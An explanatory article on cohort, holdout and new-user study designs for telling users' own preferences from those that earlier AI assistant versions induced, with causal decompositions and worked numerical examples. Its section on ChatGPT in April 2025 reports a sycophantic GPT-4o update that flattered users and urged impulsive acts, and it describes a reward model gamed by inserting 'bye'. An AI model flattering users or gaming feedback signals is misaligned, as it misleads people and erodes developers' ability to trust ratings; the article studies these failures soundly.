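# Cohort, holdout and new-user comparisons: telling users' own preferences from those an earlier AI model induced

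## Why feedback may reflect the previous model

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on human feedback, in the form of ratings of single answers and choices between two answers to the same request. Many of the people who give this feedback have used earlier versions of the same assistant for months or years, and they may have come to like what those versions did. If so, their feedback would partly reflect preferences they formed by using the earlier versions.

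Cohort, holdout and new-user comparisons are study designs for telling preferences that an earlier model induced from those people would have had anyway. Researchers compare groups of people with different histories of use and measure whether their preferences also differ. Most of the methods come from experiments on search engines, advertising and recommendation. Research on assistants is recent and limited, partly because, as *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out, private companies hold most of the records of how people use chatbots over long periods.

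### How developers train on feedback

Training begins with a base model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does next. Staff first fine-tune the base model on good example answers written by people and existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals include ratings of correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

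People cannot read and rate every answer that a model writes during this stage, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts. For choices between two answers a common tool is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used for the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the formula turns two scores into a probability:

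P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For a simple reaction, the reward model estimates the chance that an answer will receive it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such a model for the heart emoji in Meta's general assistant. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the team raised the share with hearts to a tenth of its million training examples.

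Developers disagree about whose judgments to use. Large companies employ full-time annotators, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) compares them with ordinary users, who are easy to reach but are not obliged to judge carefully. Nie and colleagues used annotators' choices as their main reward and gave a smaller role to users' behaviour, which they found noisy. Han and colleagues argued instead that annotators following a rulebook do not represent the public, and trained on users' heart reactions alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

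Each team's reward model received the conversation so far and the answer, but not the person's exposure history (which model versions they had used, when, how much and in what setting). Someone who picks the warmer of two answers on their first day of use therefore contributes the same data point as someone who does so after a year with a warm assistant.

### The loop from one version to the next

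Suppose version 1 of an assistant writes long, warm answers, with several paragraphs where one would do and encouragement at the start and end. In the months after its release, some users learn to skim for the part they need, some begin to find short answers curt, and some dislike the style and stop using the product. The developer then collects ratings and choices from the remaining users, trains a reward model on this feedback, and trains version 2 to score well on the reward model. If users' liking for long, warm answers grew during those months, the reward model has learned that preference, and version 2 writes that way too. The developer releases version 2 to mostly the same people, whose ratings will help train version 3.

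*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes the same feedback loop in software that suggests videos or products. The system makes recommendations, collects users' responses and retrains on them, so its past recommendations shape the data it learns from.

Feedback can reflect the previous model in several ways without any change in users' tastes. Users can rate only the answers they receive. Those who dislike the model's style drop out (attrition), and their ratings are no longer collected. Fine-tuning on answers from existing models also passes on their style directly, without involving users. So if version 2's raters reward what version 1 did, that is weak evidence that version 1 created their taste.

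Meta trained its chat characters partly on data from people who were already using them. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model from January 2024, the last eight after the public launch that July. With each update, they rebuilt part of the training set from the latest user traffic. They took prompts that people had written to the deployed characters, generated several candidate answers to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest if it passed a threshold. They also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes. The annotators, who worked for Meta's data vendors, had experience of the models too, because they chatted with each finished version through an internal interface.

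However, users' preferences do not always follow changes in the model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but real users engaged with version 12 2.9% less deeply. The team concluded that it had trained the model to a point where the reward model's scores no longer meant much.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

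The best-known case of user feedback misleading a developer came from OpenAI and involved an A/B test, a routine experiment. In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, gives one group the current version and the other the new one, and compares average outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, habits and everything else, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is due to the version. *Measuring Service Level Learning Effects in Search via Query Randomized Experiments* (2023) describes this as the usual way to test changes to search engines and similar systems. Meta's tests of its characters ran for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

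On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its postmortem a week later, the company judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

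OpenAI's checks before launch had mostly looked good, but none specifically tested for sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. By Sunday the company had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

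The episode shows why feedback needs interpreting, but not that ChatGPT had induced a taste for flattery. People may have enjoyed agreement long before they used an AI assistant, and OpenAI published no comparison of users by what they had used before. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. That explanation is consistent with users coming to enjoy flattery either less or more.

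Han and colleagues encountered a milder form of the same problem. When they trained a model heavily on heart reactions, the rate of those reactions rose by 28% in a live test. The model's answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. The share of its messages containing "bye" also rose, from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation. The reward model had partly learned a habit in how people use the heart button. Users may also have had earlier experience with Meta's assistant, so we can't tell from the result whether they had always liked cheerful answers or had learned to like them.

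### Native and induced preferences

To put that question exactly takes a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under other circumstances. A user's *native preference* is the preference the user would have expressed without exposure to a stated earlier model. The *induced preference* is the part of the present preference that the exposure caused:

induced preference = preference given the user's actual history − preference given the baseline history

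Suppose a user now picks the long, warm answer over a short, plain one in 70 of 100 comparisons, and would have picked it in 50 if she had never used version 1. Her native preference is 50% and the induced part is 20 points. The induced part can also be negative, because people tire of things. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which people found companionable models 11 points more engaging than aloof ones at the start, but only 4 points more engaging at the end.

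A person has either used the earlier model or not, so no one can observe that person's current preferences under both conditions. Researchers have to estimate the missing preferences from other people, and every design in this field is a way of finding suitable people for the comparison.

The loop matters more if a developer learns the reward function from users after the system has influenced them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a toy example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob at first wants a system never to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he comes to believe them and wants to see nothing else. A reward function learned from Bob before this change leads the system to leave him alone, while one learned afterwards leads it to keep showing him the theories, which the paper calls reward lock-in. The mathematics does not settle which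 Bob's preferences to follow, since an example with the same structure can make the influence seem welcome. Establishing that a preference was induced therefore does not settle whether it deserves less weight.

A user's native preferences may also differ from their original ones, because tastes change for reasons unrelated to the product. What a user preferred the day before sign-up may not be what they would prefer today without the product. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers two baselines for a "natural" change of taste. The first is the user's initial preferences, which proved crude. The second is the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. In the paper's simulation, tastes drifted under the random recommender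 too, in the opposite direction from the one in which engagement-seeking recommenders pushed them. An assistant has no obvious equivalent of the random recommender, because every answer has some length and some tone.

### Three baselines

A claim about users' own preferences therefore means little without a stated baseline. For assistants, it is useful to distinguish three baselines: no use of any AI, no use of this developer's models, and no use of the previous version.

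Imagine Ana, who has used one developer's assistant for two years and now picks the long, warm answer 70% of the time. Without any AI she would have gone on with search engines and colleagues' emails, and would find such answers padded. Without this developer she would have used a rival's assistant, which happens to be nearly as effusive. Without the previous version she would have stayed on the one before it, which was terse. With invented figures for each case:

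| Baseline | What Ana would have used | Native preference for the long, warm answer | Induced part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Search engines, other people | 40% | 30 points |
| None of this developer's models | A rival's warm assistant | 60% | 10 points |
| No previous version | The developer's older, terse version | 50% | 20 points |

All three rows describe Ana on the same day. The induced part of her preference does not shrink steadily as the baseline narrows, because it depends on what she would have used instead, which was a warm rival in one case and a terse predecessor in another.

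The first baseline is closest to what most people would call a person's own taste, but it is the hardest to observe. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so people who have never used an assistant are likely to be unusual in other ways. They also still read AI-written text and talk to people who use assistants, a problem known as contamination. For the second baseline, a developer can study its own new users, though its records will rarely show which other assistants they have used. The third is the only baseline a developer can create at will, by withholding a version from some of its users. It is also the most directly relevant to whether ratings gathered under version 1 are suitable for training version 2. However, it treats any tastes instilled by older versions and rival assistants as the users' own.

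### Comparing people with different pasts

An ordinary A/B test measures none of these quantities because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of past experience, which is also what makes the test useful. If half of all users have spent a year with version 1, so has about half of each group, and the test measures which version people with that mix of experience prefer now.

Short tests can also mislead about long-run effects. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a streaming service that adds advertisements. In the paper's simulations, built on the click records of 41,768 users, the average gain in clicks was 0.32 in the first week, while the estimated long-run gain was 0.02. The researchers wrote this decay into the simulation, so the figures show how far a one-week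 result can mislead, but not how often it does.

To study induced preferences, researchers need groups with different histories with the assistant. The easiest method is to show the same answers to users with short and long tenure, the time since a person first signed up or used the assistant, but these groups may have differed from the start. A holdout group avoids this problem because the developer withholds a model or feature from randomly chosen users for months. Experimenters can also give random groups different versions for a while and then give everyone the same one, so that any remaining difference comes from the earlier versions. Or they can compare users who have had long exposure to the new model with randomly chosen users who first encounter it on the day of measurement. In controlled trials, researchers recruit volunteers, assign them to assistants that behave differently and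 question them repeatedly over several weeks. Without randomisation, researchers can use logs of who used which version and when, along with outages and withdrawals that cut some people off for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

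## Theory: what each comparison estimates

A change of taste is only one reason why two groups of users with different histories can rate an assistant differently. In *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, Munro and colleagues (2023) built a causal model that separates some of these reasons. They designed it for actions such as clicks on personalized platforms, but it also describes feedback on an assistant if ratings replace clicks.

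### Three effects of a new model

In the model, a rating Y depends on what the system shows the user, S, and on the user's state, U, which is everything about the user that affects how they rate what they see. Past exposure can change both. An assistant with memory adapts its answers to earlier conversations, which changes S, and the user gets used to the assistant, which changes U.

Suppose a developer replaced a terse model with a warm one six months ago. The subscript 1 stands for the warm model and 0 for the terse one. S has two subscripts, the first for the model answering now and the second for the model used in the past conversations the system has adapted to. S₁₀ is what the warm model shows when the system has adapted only to conversations with the terse one. U has one subscript, for the model the user has been using. Y(S₁₀, U₀) is the average rating users would give the warm model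 if they had previously used only the terse one and the system had adapted only to those conversations. Statisticians call such quantities potential outcomes, because each is defined whether or not anyone was ever in that situation.

The total effect of the change compares a world with the warm model, past and present, to a world without it:

total effect = Y(S₁₁, U₁) − Y(S₀₀, U₀)

It is the sum of three parts:

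direct effect = Y(S₁₀, U₀) − Y(S₀₀, U₀)

user learning effect = Y(S₁₀, U₁) − Y(S₁₀, U₀)

personalisation effect = Y(S₁₁, U₁) − Y(S₁₀, U₁)

The direct effect is the immediate change in ratings when people who have used only the terse model get the warm one. The user learning effect is the change due to their having used the warm model, with the system's behaviour held fixed. The personalisation effect is the change due to the system having adapted to them, with their own state held fixed. Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the total.

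Suppose people who have only used the terse model rate it 60 out of 100 on average (all ratings here are invented). The same people would rate the warm model 64 when they first used it, 67 once they were used to it, and 72 once its memory had also filled up. The direct effect is 4 points, user learning 3 and personalisation 5, for a total of 12.

The split between user learning and personalisation depends partly on the order of the steps. If the system adapts first and the user second, and people value the memory only after learning how to use it, the estimate for user learning will be larger and the one for personalisation smaller, but the total will still be 12. Researchers who estimate user learning therefore have to state which system behaviour they held fixed.

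Researchers can sometimes isolate S by having the same person judge two models in one sitting, which keeps U the same. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on ratings pooled from many people, and another on the same ratings with an added component fitted to each participant's own ratings from two years earlier. The individually fitted model scored about 1.5 points higher out of 100. Personalisation can also lower ratings. Models given a written description of the user scored 3.6 points below an unpersonalised one, largely because they wrote shorter answers.

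### Why a long A/B test gives only the total

An A/B test that runs for six months captures learning, because users in the treatment group have had time to learn, but it doesn't separate learning from the treatment's other effects.

After six months, people in the treatment group receive S₁₁ and are in state U₁, while people in the control group receive S₀₀ and are in state U₀. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, so if nobody leaves, the difference between their average ratings estimates the total effect, Y(S₁₁, U₁) − Y(S₀₀, U₀). Splitting the total also requires Y(S₁₀, U₀) and Y(S₁₀, U₁). By then nobody in the test is in either situation, so the recorded ratings don't determine these two averages.

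On the first day of the test, treated users have no history with the warm model, so the difference on that day is the direct effect. This helps a little, but the direct effect may change over six months. The table gives three possible cases, again with invented figures. In all three, the warm model leads by 4 points on the first day and by 12 points after six months, and the lead can grow along the same curve.

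| What happened over six months | Direct effect at the end | User learning | Personalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users changed | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| The assistant's memory filled up | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Exam season made warm answers welcome to everyone, newcomers included | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A developer with only the test's average ratings could not tell which of these worlds it was in, however many users it enrolled.

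Extra assumptions can rule out some of the worlds. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, estimated user learning at Microsoft from ordinary A/B tests by a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in the treatment group since the first period and subtracted the change in the control group:

estimated learning = (treatment now − treatment at start) − (control now − control at start)

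If the control group stays at 60, the result is (72 − 64) − (60 − 60) = 8 points in all three worlds, but it equals user learning only in the first. The method assumes that the treatment's immediate effect does not vary with the calendar, which rules out the exam season. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large seasonal distortions rare in practice. Munro and colleagues also require that there be no personalisation, which rules out the filling memory. This condition is harder to accept for an assistant that remembers its users.

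Researchers can instead create one of the missing situations by introducing randomly chosen people to the warm model later, on the day of measurement. This removes the calendar problem, since both groups rate the same model on the same day, but following learning over time requires many groups. In a 14-day simulation with a known learning curve, Sadeghi and colleagues estimated the curve's starting height with a standard error of 0.105 when they split users into 14 groups, compared with 0.049 for difference-in-differences with two groups. Difference-in-differences is more precise because it compares large groups with their own earlier behaviour, provided its assumptions hold.

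### Why user learning is not the same as a change of taste

User learning, U, covers everything that past exposure changed in the user, so even a perfect estimate of it would not isolate induced preference. After six months with the warm model, people may rate the same answer differently for several reasons. They may like warmth more. They may also have learned to find the useful sentence in a long answer, or to trust the assistant and check it less. Their standard of comparison may have risen, so that an answer they once rated 80 now gets 70.

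An experiment on Microsoft's news homepage illustrates learning without any obvious change of taste. Microsoft replaced a button leading to Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The gap then shrank quickly over the following days. Sadeghi and colleagues found a statistically significant learning effect. They believe people kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, until they understood what the button now did. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users.

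Trust can change in the same way. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Microsoft deliberately showed some users of its search engine, Bing, less relevant results. These users first worked harder at rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Presumably they still wanted relevant results as much as before.

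The parts of U can also offset each other. If six months of warm answers raised people's liking for warmth by 5 points but also raised their expectations enough to cancel that gain, the user learning effect would be zero even though their tastes had changed. A positive result is ambiguous too. If it came from skill at reading long answers, it may be a poor guide to which style people would choose for a task where that skill is no help.

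*PRISM-X* gives some indication that familiarity with AI can grow a great deal while stated preferences stay much the same. In 2023, when 5.3% of its participants used language models daily, they described how they wanted AI to behave. By 2025, 32.3% used them daily, and the share calling themselves very familiar with such models had nearly doubled to 49.4%. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed participants their old statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The only theme to become significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%. These results are weak evidence about taste, however, because people tend to endorse a statement they know they wrote, they may not notice changes in what they enjoy, and the study had no group that stayed away from AI for those two years.

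An assistant's answers depend on what the user asks, a complication that is less pronounced for a page of recommendations. Experienced users may write clearer requests or bring harder tasks. If everyone rates answers to their own requests, a change in the user also changes S, and the two are no longer separate. Researchers can avoid this by showing every participant the same requests and answers. This also removes personalisation, but participants are then reacting to somebody else's conversation, and they may react differently to their own.

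### Who joined and who stayed

The comparisons so far have used random groups. Comparing new users with long-tenured ones adds two more terms, which come from differences between the people in each group. These terms can produce a gap even if the assistant never changed anyone.

In a tenure comparison everyone uses the warm model today, and the new users have no past with any of the developer's models. The baseline is therefore no use of this developer's assistant, whereas in the A/B test it was continued use of the terse version. Call the rating that a person would give the warm model today, without any such past, their *fresh rating*. For new users it is simply the rating they give. For long-tenured users nobody can observe it. The gap between the groups then breaks up as follows:

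observed gap = user learning + personalisation (among long-tenured users who remain) + who stayed + who joined

who stayed = fresh rating of early joiners who remain − fresh rating of all early joiners

who joined = fresh rating of all early joiners − fresh rating of recent joiners

The first term is positive if people who dislike warmth have left. The second can be positive or negative. For example, early joiners may have been programmers who wanted short answers, while later ones came for conversation, in which case the second term would hide some of the learning. The ratings alone don't show how large either term is.

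Recording more about each user and adjusting for it statistically helps only if the records include whatever made the groups differ. Sigerson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, give free time as an example of a trait that platforms rarely observe but that makes people both more active now and more likely to stay. They also cite a test of such adjustments at Pandora, a music-streaming service that, for 21 months, randomly varied how many advertisements people heard. Researchers compared the experiment's results with estimates from non-randomised methods, including some with many control variables. Those estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Advertising load is very different from taste in prose, but the adjustments failed because of unrecorded differences between people, and that problem applies at least as much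 to assistants.

Comparing heavy with light users inside a randomised treatment group brings back the same problem. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that in the Microsoft homepage test, the people with the most days of exposure were probably also the most loyal. A trend across days of exposure can therefore reflect a changing mix of people.

Randomisation removes the term for who joined, but the term for who stayed remains because the treatment may drive people away. In their streaming simulation, Simionato and colleagues also made treated users leave faster. The long-run gain in clicks was near zero, but this average covered only users who were still active. It hid a fall of 0.70, on the paper's scale, in the total value that users generated over their remaining time on the service.

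When the outcome is clicks, analysts can partly correct for people who leave by counting them as zero, since they make no clicks. This doesn't work for ratings, because people who have left still have opinions that nobody collected. Researchers studying ratings must therefore either question the people who left or assume that those missing from each group are similar.

### What simulated users can establish

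In a simulation the researcher writes the rules for both S and U, and so can observe quantities that are missing from real data. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation to study, among other things, whether new users of a recommender have a very different experience from people with a longer history. Its simulated users have fixed habits of choice, so U cannot change, and any drift in what they receive must come from the system's response to their growing histories.

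One test used a large recommender in commercial operation. Each simulated newcomer began with a single random item, on average at about the 50th percentile of popularity. For newcomers who picked at random from whatever they were offered, the first recommendations were 34 percentile points higher. After 50 choices the recommendations were still at about the 83rd percentile, so short and longer histories led to items of similar popularity on average. Individual paths varied, with popularity rising along 41% of them and drifting down on most others. A second test used a simpler recommender trained on a million film ratings and continued the real histories of 6,040 people. It also began with very popular items, but moved steadily towards less popular ones over 150 choices, so the effect of a longer history depended on the recommender.

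Yao and colleagues deliberately made their simulated users unrealistic, because users who choose at random make it easier to see what a system does by itself. The design can't show whether real users' tastes change, because it assumes from the start that they don't.

Theoretical models can instead assume that recommendations change users' preferences. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed an algorithm designed for fixed tastes when users' preferences move towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions the algorithm still learned what the population liked. They also proved that it can polarise preferences when it concentrates on items that already seem to do well and rarely tries others. How strongly recommendations attract real people is an input to the model, so it has to be estimated from other evidence.

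Results can also depend on small choices in the code. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) replicated a simulation in which recommenders made users' behaviour more alike than an ideal system would. The original measured this by pairing each user with the most similar other user, based on the algorithm's changing estimates of their tastes. The replication at first paired users by their true tastes, a difference of one line among hundreds, and two of the algorithms then appeared to make users less alike than the ideal system did. Both definitions are reasonable, and few readers would notice which one was used.

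Researchers studying assistants increasingly ask a language model to play the user. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile and stated values. When it held its own conversations, it reproduced the overall ranking of the four assistants almost exactly, but it picked the person's actual favourite in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. When it read the real conversations, this rose to 40%. People's own scores and rankings identified the same favourite 69% of the time.

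Simulated users are also easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than people, pushed back less when the assistant made mistakes, and rated it more favourably. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. Newer models may do better, but in this study models with greater general ability did not reliably simulate users more faithfully.

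A language model playing a user with a year's experience has only a description of that year, so its ratings reflect its training and instructions rather than preferences the experience induced. Comparing it with a simulated newcomer measures how the language model portrays experience. Simulations are better suited to testing the methods, because researchers can insert a known learning effect, a known rate of departure and a known amount of personalisation, then check whether a proposed comparison gives the right number.

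### The designs compared

The table applies the same notation to the main designs. "Who stayed" appears in every row because people can leave any of these groups. Only the holdout compares groups that use different models on the day of measurement, so only its estimate necessarily includes the direct effect.

| Design | Difference taken | Effects it contains | Assumption needed to read it as user learning |
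|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure comparison | Long-tenured users − new users, all on the warm model today | User learning, personalisation, who joined, who stayed | The two groups would have given the same fresh ratings, and the system has not adapted to either |
| Holdout | Users given the warm model − randomly chosen users kept on the terse one: Y(S₁₁, U₁) − Y(S₀₀, U₀) | Direct effect, user learning, personalisation, who stayed | The direct effect is known from elsewhere, there is no personalisation, departures are alike, and held-out users do not meet similar models elsewhere |
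| Post-period | Randomly assigned groups with different pasts, after everyone moves to one model; if that is the warm one, Y(S₁₁, U₁) − Y(S₁₀, U₀) | User learning, personalisation, who stayed | What users learned has not faded, the other group has not caught up, the system no longer uses their histories, and departures are alike |
| Newly exposed group | Randomly chosen users with a long past on the warm model − randomly chosen users meeting it today: Y(S₁₁, U₁) − Y(S₁₀, U₀) | User learning, personalisation, who stayed | The system treats both groups alike despite their histories, and departures are alike |
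| Exposure records | Users with more recorded exposure − similar users with less, on the same model today | User learning, personalisation, and whatever remains of who joined and who stayed after adjustment | Among users who look alike in the records, exposure is unrelated to fresh ratings; the records are complete; and there is no personalisation |

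## Observation: new users against long-tenured users

The easiest way to look for induced preferences is to compare newcomers with long-tenured users on the same day. A developer picks some people who signed up this week and some who signed up a year ago, shows both groups the same pairs of answers to the same requests, and counts how often each group prefers the warmer answer. This takes a few days, requires only each user's sign-up date, which developers already have, and doesn't involve withholding a new model from anyone.

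New and long-tenured users see the same answers, so personalisation can't explain the gap between them. The gap reflects user learning, which includes skill as well as taste, and differences between the people who stayed and those who joined. Many newcomers also already know a rival assistant.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has two types of user (all figures are invented). On first use, type A picks the warmer answer 60% of the time and type B 40%. Last year's joiners were half A and half B, so as newcomers they would have picked it 50% of the time on average. Over the year, 80% of type A stayed but only 40% of type B. Of every 100 people who joined, 40 of type A and 20 of type B remain. Even if the year had changed nobody's preferences, the remaining users would pick the warmer answer more often than the original group:

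(2/3 × 60%) + (1/3 × 40%) = 53.3%

Exposure added 4 points to everyone's preference, which brings the long-tenured group to 57.3%. This year's joiners are 30% type A and 70% type B, so their figure is:

(0.3 × 60%) + (0.7 × 40%) = 46%

The developer therefore observes a gap of 11.3 points, made up as follows.

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 57.3 − 53.3 | 4.0 |
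| Attrition | 53.3 − 50 | 3.3 |
| Changed mix of joiners | 50 − 46 | 4.0 |
| Total | 57.3 − 46 | 11.3 |

A developer who attributed the whole gap to exposure would overstate its effect almost threefold, and could not detect the mistake from the two observed figures. The long-tenured group would still have scored 57.3% if exposure had done nothing and only about 12% of type B had stayed. The gap can also be smaller than the true effect. If 70% of this year's joiners had been type A, they would have scored 54%, and the gap would have been 3.3 points, compared with a true effect of 4.

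If the developer knew everyone's type, it could compare long-tenured users with newcomers of the same type. Type A users would score 64% against 60% for newcomers, and type B users 44% against 40%. Both comparisons give the correct difference of 4 percentage points. In practice, developers have only rough substitutes for type, such as country, language and the kinds of task people bring.

Even perfect records from sign-up would not remove the bias if leaving depends on how the assistant changed people. Suppose a year's use raises the preference for warmth by 8 points in half of a group and leaves the other half unchanged. The average effect is 4 points. If 80% of the people who changed stay but only 40% of the others do, the average effect among remaining users is 5.3 points. Adjusting for users' original traits could not correct this overestimate, because the two halves were identical when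 they joined.

### When the average changes but nobody does

Attrition can make people appear to change when they have not, a problem known as survivorship bias. *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018) recounts an example that Vaupel and Yashin published in 1985. The rate at which released convicts return to prison falls over time, as if they gradually reform, because those with a high risk of reoffending from the start tend to return early. The group still at liberty increasingly consists of people whose risk was always low.

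Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, built a mathematical model of the same process in recommendation. New users arrive in every period. For half of them the system makes good recommendations, with a quality of 0.75, and for the other half poor ones, with a quality of 0.25. Quality could stand for the share of recommended items that a person clicks on. Users also differ in a trait e, hidden from the system, which is either 0.75 or 0.25 and makes some people more inclined to stay. At the end of each period,

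chance of leaving = (1 − quality) × (1 − e)

People who get good recommendations leave less often, so they accumulate. In Ma's simulation of the model, the four combinations of quality and e are equally common among newcomers, whose average quality is 0.50. Once arrivals and departures balance, the average across all users is 0.625. A tenure comparison would show long-standing users clicking more than newcomers, although no individual's behaviour changes in the model.

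Ma then changed the algorithm, raising the lower quality from 0.25 to about 0.44 and reducing the higher one from 0.75 to about 0.70. In a one-period A/B test, average quality rises to 0.637 and fewer people leave. In the long run, however, average quality settles at 0.611, below where it began, and the service has about 3.5% fewer users. This is because the small loss in quality affects the larger group, whose members leave gradually.

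The model describes an idealised mature service whose former users never return, so it shows what effects attrition can have but not how large they usually are. Ma also raised the bias that attrition introduces into training data, but did not analyse it.

### Following one cohort over time

A developer can remove some of this selection by following a sign-up cohort, meaning everyone who joined in the same period. In the worked example, if the developer had asked last year's joiners to compare the same stored answers in their first week, they would have picked the warmer one 50% of the time. Those who remain now pick it 57.3% of the time, a rise of 7.3 points. This comparison excludes this year's joiners, but attrition still affects it.

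To remove the effect of attrition as well, the developer must link each person's first-week answers to their current ones. The people who stayed scored 53.3% in their first week and 57.3% now, which gives the correct rise for them, 4 points. The developer still doesn't know how another year would have affected the people who left. It also needs to have collected the first answers a year ago, so the design is no longer quick.

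Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, showed that grouping users by when they joined can reverse an apparent trend. They studied 1.17 billion comments and 114 million submissions posted on the discussion site Reddit between 2007 and 2014, and grouped users by the year of their first post. Between 2008 and 2014, the comments of people who had joined in 2008 became 16% longer, and comments from every other cohort the researchers could follow also lengthened. Over the same years, the average comment across the whole site became 14% shorter, which on its own might suggest that people were making less effort.

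The overall average comment length fell even as each cohort's own average rose, because newer cohorts wrote shorter comments and were much larger. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in each group reverses when the groups are combined.

In the same data, a tenure comparison would have exaggerated the change. In 2014, people who had joined in 2008 wrote comments 39% longer than those of people who had joined in 2013. But the 2008 joiners' comments had lengthened by only 16% since their first year. Most of the gap was there from the start, because the 2008 joiners' first-year comments were 21% longer than those of the 2013 joiners.

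Barbosa and colleagues also found that the average number of posts per active user rose with time since the first post because less active people left, not because individuals became more active with experience. When the researchers divided each cohort by how long its members went on posting, those who left early had posted less from the beginning, while those who stayed for years started at a high level and remained there or declined slightly.

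Attrition had the opposite effect on comment length. Comments lengthened over time among both early and late leavers, but people who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner, which held down the cohort averages. On a single site, attrition created an apparent change in one habit and hid part of a change in another, so an analyst can't assume that it always exaggerates the effect of experience.

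Posting habits are not preferences. Votes would have been closer to ratings, but Reddit's public data did not show who voted for what or when. The cohort trends also can't fully explain why people's comments grew longer as they spent more time on Reddit, because something about the site in those years may have encouraged everyone to write more.

### Tenure, date and sign-up date

This difficulty is an instance of what demographers call the age-period-cohort problem. For users of an assistant, the three quantities are tenure, today's date and the sign-up date, and any two determine the third:

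tenure = today's date − sign-up date

Each can affect ratings in its own way. Tenure matters if using the assistant changes people. Today's date matters if something changes everyone, such as a popular rival or a public scandal about flattery. The sign-up date matters if different kinds of people join at different times. If each effect is a straight line,

rating = constant + a × tenure + p × today's date + c × sign-up date

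where a, p and c are the changes in rating per year. Researchers who want to know what experience does are looking for a. The possible comparisons give them only combinations:

| Comparison | What changes between the groups | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tenured and new users on one day | Tenure is longer, sign-up date is earlier | a − c |
| The same people over time | Tenure is longer, date is later | a + p |
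| This year's newcomers and last year's | Date is later, sign-up date is later | p + c |

The comparison of newcomers adds no information to the other two, because p + c is the difference between a + p and a − c. That leaves two equations for three unknowns. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains that a researcher can add any number to a and c, subtract the same number from p, and fit the data equally well.

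The psychologist Julia Rohrer gives an example with simulated data in the LIFE Newsletter (2025). A score rises by 0.4 points for each year of age, falls by 0.3 for each calendar year, and is 0.5 higher for each later year of birth. Following people over time shows a rise of 0.1 points a year (0.4 − 0.3). Comparing older with younger people on one day shows a fall of 0.1 points per year of age (0.4 − 0.5). The two results have opposite signs, and neither is close to the true effect of age, 0.4.

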